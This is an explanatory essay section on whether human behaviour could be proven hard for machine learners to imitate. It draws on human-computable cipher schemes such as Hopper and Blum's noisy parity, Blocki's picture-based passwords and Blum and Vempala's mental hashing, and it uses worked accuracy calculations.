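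The measurements rule out nearly all distributions, including those used in the Ingenia theorem, whose inputs look like noise. But they don't rule out every distribution that is hard to learn. Suppose we keep the photographs in ImageNet and replace each label with the output of a pseudorandom function of the photograph's pixels. The photographs' power spectrum, sparse filter responses and intrinsic dimension stay the same, but no efficient learner can predict the new labels.

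Text can also hide a rule that is hard to learn. An author could type one or two spaces after each sentence according to a pseudorandom function of that sentence, always with the same secret key. With sentences of 100 characters, this adds at most a hundredth of a bit per character, and no efficient test could distinguish the spacing from coin flips. Statistics of this kind therefore can't rule out such rules in human behaviour, though they can put an upper bound on how much of the text the rules could account for.

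A proof that human behaviour is learnable would need properties that human data has and that guarantee that some efficient learner succeeds. Theorists have found properties that give this guarantee, such as independent input bits or targets that a learner can build up one small step at a time. Human data clearly lacks the first, and nobody has shown that it has the second in general. Researchers have measured other properties that human data does have, but no theorem derives the learnability of human behaviour from them.

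## What would it take to prove that human data itself is hard to learn from?

No theorem shows that human behaviour is learnable, so a theorem showing the opposite might still be true. Guerzhoy thinks somebody could conceivably reduce a known hard problem to AI-by-Learning on genuine human data, although the attempt would fail if that version of the problem turned out not to be hard. He describes three barriers to such a proof. First, nobody has defined the human data distribution mathematically. Second, it is easy to pick out subsets of behaviour that no learner could predict, but harder to show that they matter. Third, every real learner has an inductive bias, which may suit human data even if a blind search would take too long.

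### Doing without a full definition

In his later survey of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy considers defining human-level language by a stricter Turing test, in which people, including experts, can't tell a system's output from a person's in any context. This definition requires describing the judges instead of the behaviour, which is no easier.

However, a proof might not need a full description of the data distribution. Suppose someone uses a secret key to answer certain questions. A cryptographer who has seen some of the answers could mix them into recordings of ordinary human behaviour and train a learner on the mixture. If the learner can learn from anyone's data, including data from people with such keys, it will predict the answers to new questions, and the cryptographer will have broken the cipher. The recordings supply the rest of the distribution, so nobody needs a formula for it.

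This reduction gives the learner only data that people could have produced, unlike the reduction behind the Ingenia theorem. It works only if people can carry out the cipher and a program that gets questions about the cipher wrong counts as a failure.

### Ciphers that people can carry out

People can compute cryptographic functions on paper. In *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper* (2014), Ken Shirriff worked through part of SHA-256, the hash function that Bitcoin uses. One round took 16 minutes and 45 seconds, so a full Bitcoin hash of 128 rounds would take about a day and a half.

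Working memory is too small for that calculation, but the repair needs only one suitable function. Cryptographers have looked for functions that people can compute mentally, so that they can log in safely while somebody is watching. Hopper and Blum, in *Secure Human Identification Protocols*, adapted noisy parity for this purpose. The user memorises a few secret positions, and the computer shows a long string of digits. The user adds up the digits in the secret positions and replies with the last digit of the sum, but occasionally gives a random reply deliberately.

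Hopper and Blum connected a system of this kind to a Coke machine, which gave a free drink to anyone who could log in. Each login required answers to seven strings of length 200, and the secret had 15 positions. In one week, 54 people made 195 attempts and succeeded in 155 of them, taking 166 seconds on average.

This secret was too short to be safe. There are about 10^22 ways to choose 15 positions out of 200, but the best attack Hopper and Blum knew works with halves of the secret, and there are only about 5 × 10^13 of those. With strings of 1,000 digits and 19 secret positions, the same attack would take about 3 × 10^23 steps.

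*Towards Human Computable Passwords* (Blocki, Blum and colleagues, 2014) proposed a function that needs no deliberate errors. The user memorises a random digit for each of, for example, 100 pictures. A challenge shows ten pictures numbered 0 to 9 and four others. The user adds the memorised digits for two of the four, and the last digit of the sum selects one of the ten numbered pictures. The user then adds that picture's memorised digit to those of the remaining two and replies with the last digit of the total. After some practice, Blocki could do calculations of this length in 7.5 seconds.

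Blocki and colleagues proved that anyone who can predict the replies better than by guessing can reconstruct much of the secret. They ran a constraint solver (similar to a SAT solver) on 1,000 replies from a user with 50 pictures, and it failed to find the memorised digits. A learner with unlimited time would need only a number of replies proportional to the number of pictures, so the obstacle is computation, not a lack of information.

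### Visible steps, public code and missing keys

Small working memory therefore doesn't rule out the repair. Mental arithmetic also helps a defender of the Ingenia theorem because it leaves no written steps for a learner to use. If users of the picture scheme wrote down every digit they recalled, each reply would reveal five digits of the secret, and about 100 replies would reveal nearly all of it.

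SHA-256 is a poor candidate because it has no key and its code is public, so Guerzhoy's point about Python code in the training data applies to it. The code for the picture scheme isn't secret either, but it is useless without the memorised digits.

So the repair needs a key that is missing from the data, and then other people can't predict the answers any more than a machine can. This is a serious problem because AI-by-Learning counts a program as successful if it gives any answer that people may give in that situation. Suppose the data comes from many users with different keys, and a challenge doesn't indicate whose key applies. Every digit could then be somebody's reply, so a program that always replies "7" is right every time. In Hopper and Blum's scheme, that program succeeds even with a single user, because the deliberate errors make every digit possible.

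The repair therefore requires a function without random errors, such as the picture scheme, and a learner that has to imitate one particular person. This version of the problem is legitimate because van Rooij and colleagues allow the data to come from a single individual. But proving that it is hard would show only that machines can't work out people's passwords, and few people would call that a failure to be human-like.

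### A key that everybody has

A more interesting candidate would be a key that evolution or early development builds into every human brain. People could predict one another because they all had it, but nobody could write it into a program, because nobody would have conscious access to it. A learner that saw only situations and behaviour would fail at something people do easily, so a defender could reasonably say the failure mattered.

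There is no evidence of such a key. If one existed, there should be tasks on which people agree with each other but learners stay near chance no matter how much data they receive. Recognising objects in photographs looked like a possible case until neural networks learned to do it.

An engineer might also try to read the key directly from the brain. *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* (Herzog, Doerig and Sachse, 2023) argues that, under certain conditions, computational complexity could make it impossible, even in principle, to explain the mind in terms of the brain, even if the mind is entirely physical. If the argument is right, the engineer might be unable to read the key this way, but the argument is about explanation, and a learner can predict behaviour without explaining it.

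Hard subsets might also come from difficult reasoning, without any key. Guerzhoy discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that human-level thought requires a solution to the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out what an event leaves unchanged. The problem is intractable in general, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. Where people take a shortcut, a learner of human behaviour only has to reproduce that shortcut.

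Even if people shared a key, inductive bias would still be a barrier to a proof. There would be only one such key, so some learner would have it built in, and no proof could rule that learner out. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never discover a suitable bias for human-level AI, but points out that nobody has proved that they won't. To prove anything about all efficient learners, a theorist would have to treat the actual key as one of many that people might have had.

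### How much behaviour has to be unpredictable?

The amount of hard behaviour that a proof needs depends on the standard of success. The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose that every situation has two possible behaviours, only one of which is human-like, so that guessing succeeds half the time. A learner can predict the right behaviour in 10% of situations with 90% accuracy, and has to guess in all the others. Its overall accuracy is

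0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54%.

That is already four percentage points above chance, and the Ingenia theorem rules out much smaller margins. A learner that could predict just 0.25% of situations with 90% accuracy could beat chance by a tenth of a percentage point. A proof that ruled out such small margins on human data would therefore have to show that almost all human situations are unpredictable, including greetings and answers to simple questions. A cipher hidden in a small part of behaviour could not make the rest unpredictable.

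Ruling out a higher accuracy requires a smaller share of unpredictable situations. If a share h of situations is completely unpredictable and the learner gets all the others right, its accuracy is 1 − h/2. The table shows how large h must be to keep every learner from exceeding a given accuracy.

| Accuracy that no learner can exceed | Share of situations that must be unpredictable |
|---|---|
| 50.1% | 99.8% |
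| 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 99% | 2% |

A theorist who can use any data distribution can choose one that is unpredictable everywhere, so a low bar for the learner makes the proof only a little harder. The human distribution is given, so the low bar makes a proof about it much harder, and probably impossible.

If the standard is 99% accuracy, a hard subset of 2% would be enough, but the theorem would then be compatible with a machine that behaves like a person in the other 98% of situations. A defender could reply that rare situations matter most, such as those in which people make discoveries, and give them more weight in the average, but would then have to justify the weights. People must also be able to meet the standard. If two people who know each other well predict each other's choices only 95% of the time, a machine isn't less human-like than they are just because it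 falls short of 99%.

### Hardness for a family of human-like distributions

A theorist who can't define the human distribution could instead define a family of distributions that resemble it and try to prove this:

> For every efficient learner, there is a distribution in the family on which it fails.

A learner with one member of the family built in doesn't refute the statement, because the family has many others. The family would have to contain the human distribution, or something close to it, and exclude artificial sources such as Hirahara's secret shares. But the statement has the same form as the Ingenia theorem, and the learner might fail only on members that no human has produced. A useful theorem would also have to show that if some members are hard to learn, the human distribution is too.

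Cryptographers can show something like this for certain families. In Hopper and Blum's scheme, suppose a learner can handle only one secret in a thousand. To attack a particular user, a cryptographer rearranges the digits of every string in the same random way. This moves the secret positions to random places, so the learner has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. After 5,000 different rearrangements, the learner is more than 99% likely to have succeeded at least once, and the cryptographer can then undo the rearrangement that worked. A cryptographer can therefore turn a learner that handles even a small share of the secrets into one that handles any of them. Hopper and Blum use related arguments to support their conjecture that noisy parity is hard on typical instances as well as in the worst case.

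Nobody knows how to do the same with human behaviour. One would have to turn data from real people into data from a random member of the family, without already knowing the rule people follow.

The evidence would have to show that the human distribution belongs to the proposed family. Statistical measurements can rule a family out, but they can't confirm that the human distribution belongs to a hard one, as the example of photographs with pseudorandom labels showed. A tested theory of how people produce their behaviour would be more convincing, but Guerzhoy names the undeveloped state of cognitive science as one of the usual reasons sceptical arguments can't yet become proofs. A plausible family may also turn out to be easy to learn, as the random hierarchy model did for deep networks.

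### Hardness for typical people

An average-case theorem would state how probable each member of the family is and show that every efficient learner fails on typical members. The proof would probably need a cryptographic assumption.

One could look for evidence by asking people the same questions twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first answers. If the answers change, part of the behaviour may be chance, which no learner could predict. Answers that stay the same but that learners can't predict are more interesting, and users of the picture scheme would give such answers.

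People asked to name their first pet would produce the same result, but only because the data doesn't contain the name. To separate the two cases, researchers would need evidence that the examples determine the answer, as enough replies determine the memorised digits. That is hard to establish without already knowing what kind of rule to look for. A more practical sign would be a sudden improvement when the learner receives people's intermediate steps, although the steps might also add missing information.

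### Hardness that depends on human memory

Van Rooij's own method for intractable models suggests a further kind of theorem, which would identify the quantity responsible for the difficulty. Hopper and Blum did this for mental ciphers. They model a person as a machine with Q possible mental states that reads k secret positions in a string of n digits, one after another, and then gives one of d possible answers. For all functions of this kind, they describe an attack that takes about

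n^(k × (1 − log d / (2 log Q)))

steps. In their own scheme, the user keeps track of one digit and replies with one digit, so Q and d are both 10 and the exponent is k/2. If the user could keep track of three digits, Q would be 1,000 and the exponent 5k/6. A larger working memory gives more protection against this attack, but the exponent can never exceed k, the number of positions in the secret.

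This is a problem for a proof of intractability because people can memorise only so much, and their memories don't grow when situations become longer. If k has a fixed limit, the attack takes polynomial time, even though n^9.5 steps for a secret of 19 positions may be far too many in practice. The picture scheme has a similar limitation. Blocki and colleagues conjecture that an efficient attacker needs at least about n^1.5 replies for n pictures, or roughly 1,000 for 100 pictures. That may be more than a user ever gives, but it is still polynomial. Someone could use a longer key written in a notebook, but then the data would omit the notebook, which was plainly part of the situation.

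In *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model*, Blum and Vempala (2020) conclude that the distinction between polynomial and exponential time is irrelevant to mental computation. In their model, a person can keep only two or three items in short-term memory while calculating, and inputs are rarely longer than about 25 characters. They therefore count exact steps and ask whether an attacker can succeed within 10^24 of them, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2018 about eight weeks.

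In one of their schemes, the user memorises a random digit for each letter of the alphabet. To turn a word into a password, the user starts with the digit for the last letter, then adds the digit for each letter in order. After each addition, the user keeps only the last digit of the total and writes it down if it is below 5. To illustrate with non-random digits, if A is 1, B is 2 and so on, with only the last digit kept, GMAIL becomes 2324. They propose a generator of random-looking numbers based on this scheme, but say they have "only a hope" that its output is secure, with no proof even under reasonable assumptions.

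A concrete theorem about human data would state that no learner can reach a given accuracy within, say, 10^24 steps and a stated number of examples. It would be more relevant to engineers than a statement about growth, but would have to exclude every learner that already has the right program, or a useful part of it, built in. The evidence would have to include how much arbitrary material people memorise, how often they calculate with it, and how much of it is missing from the data. Blum and Vempala estimate that memorising a random digit for each of 26 letters takes about an hour, including later rehearsals. People remember far more than that, but much of it is words, faces and facts that other people also know.
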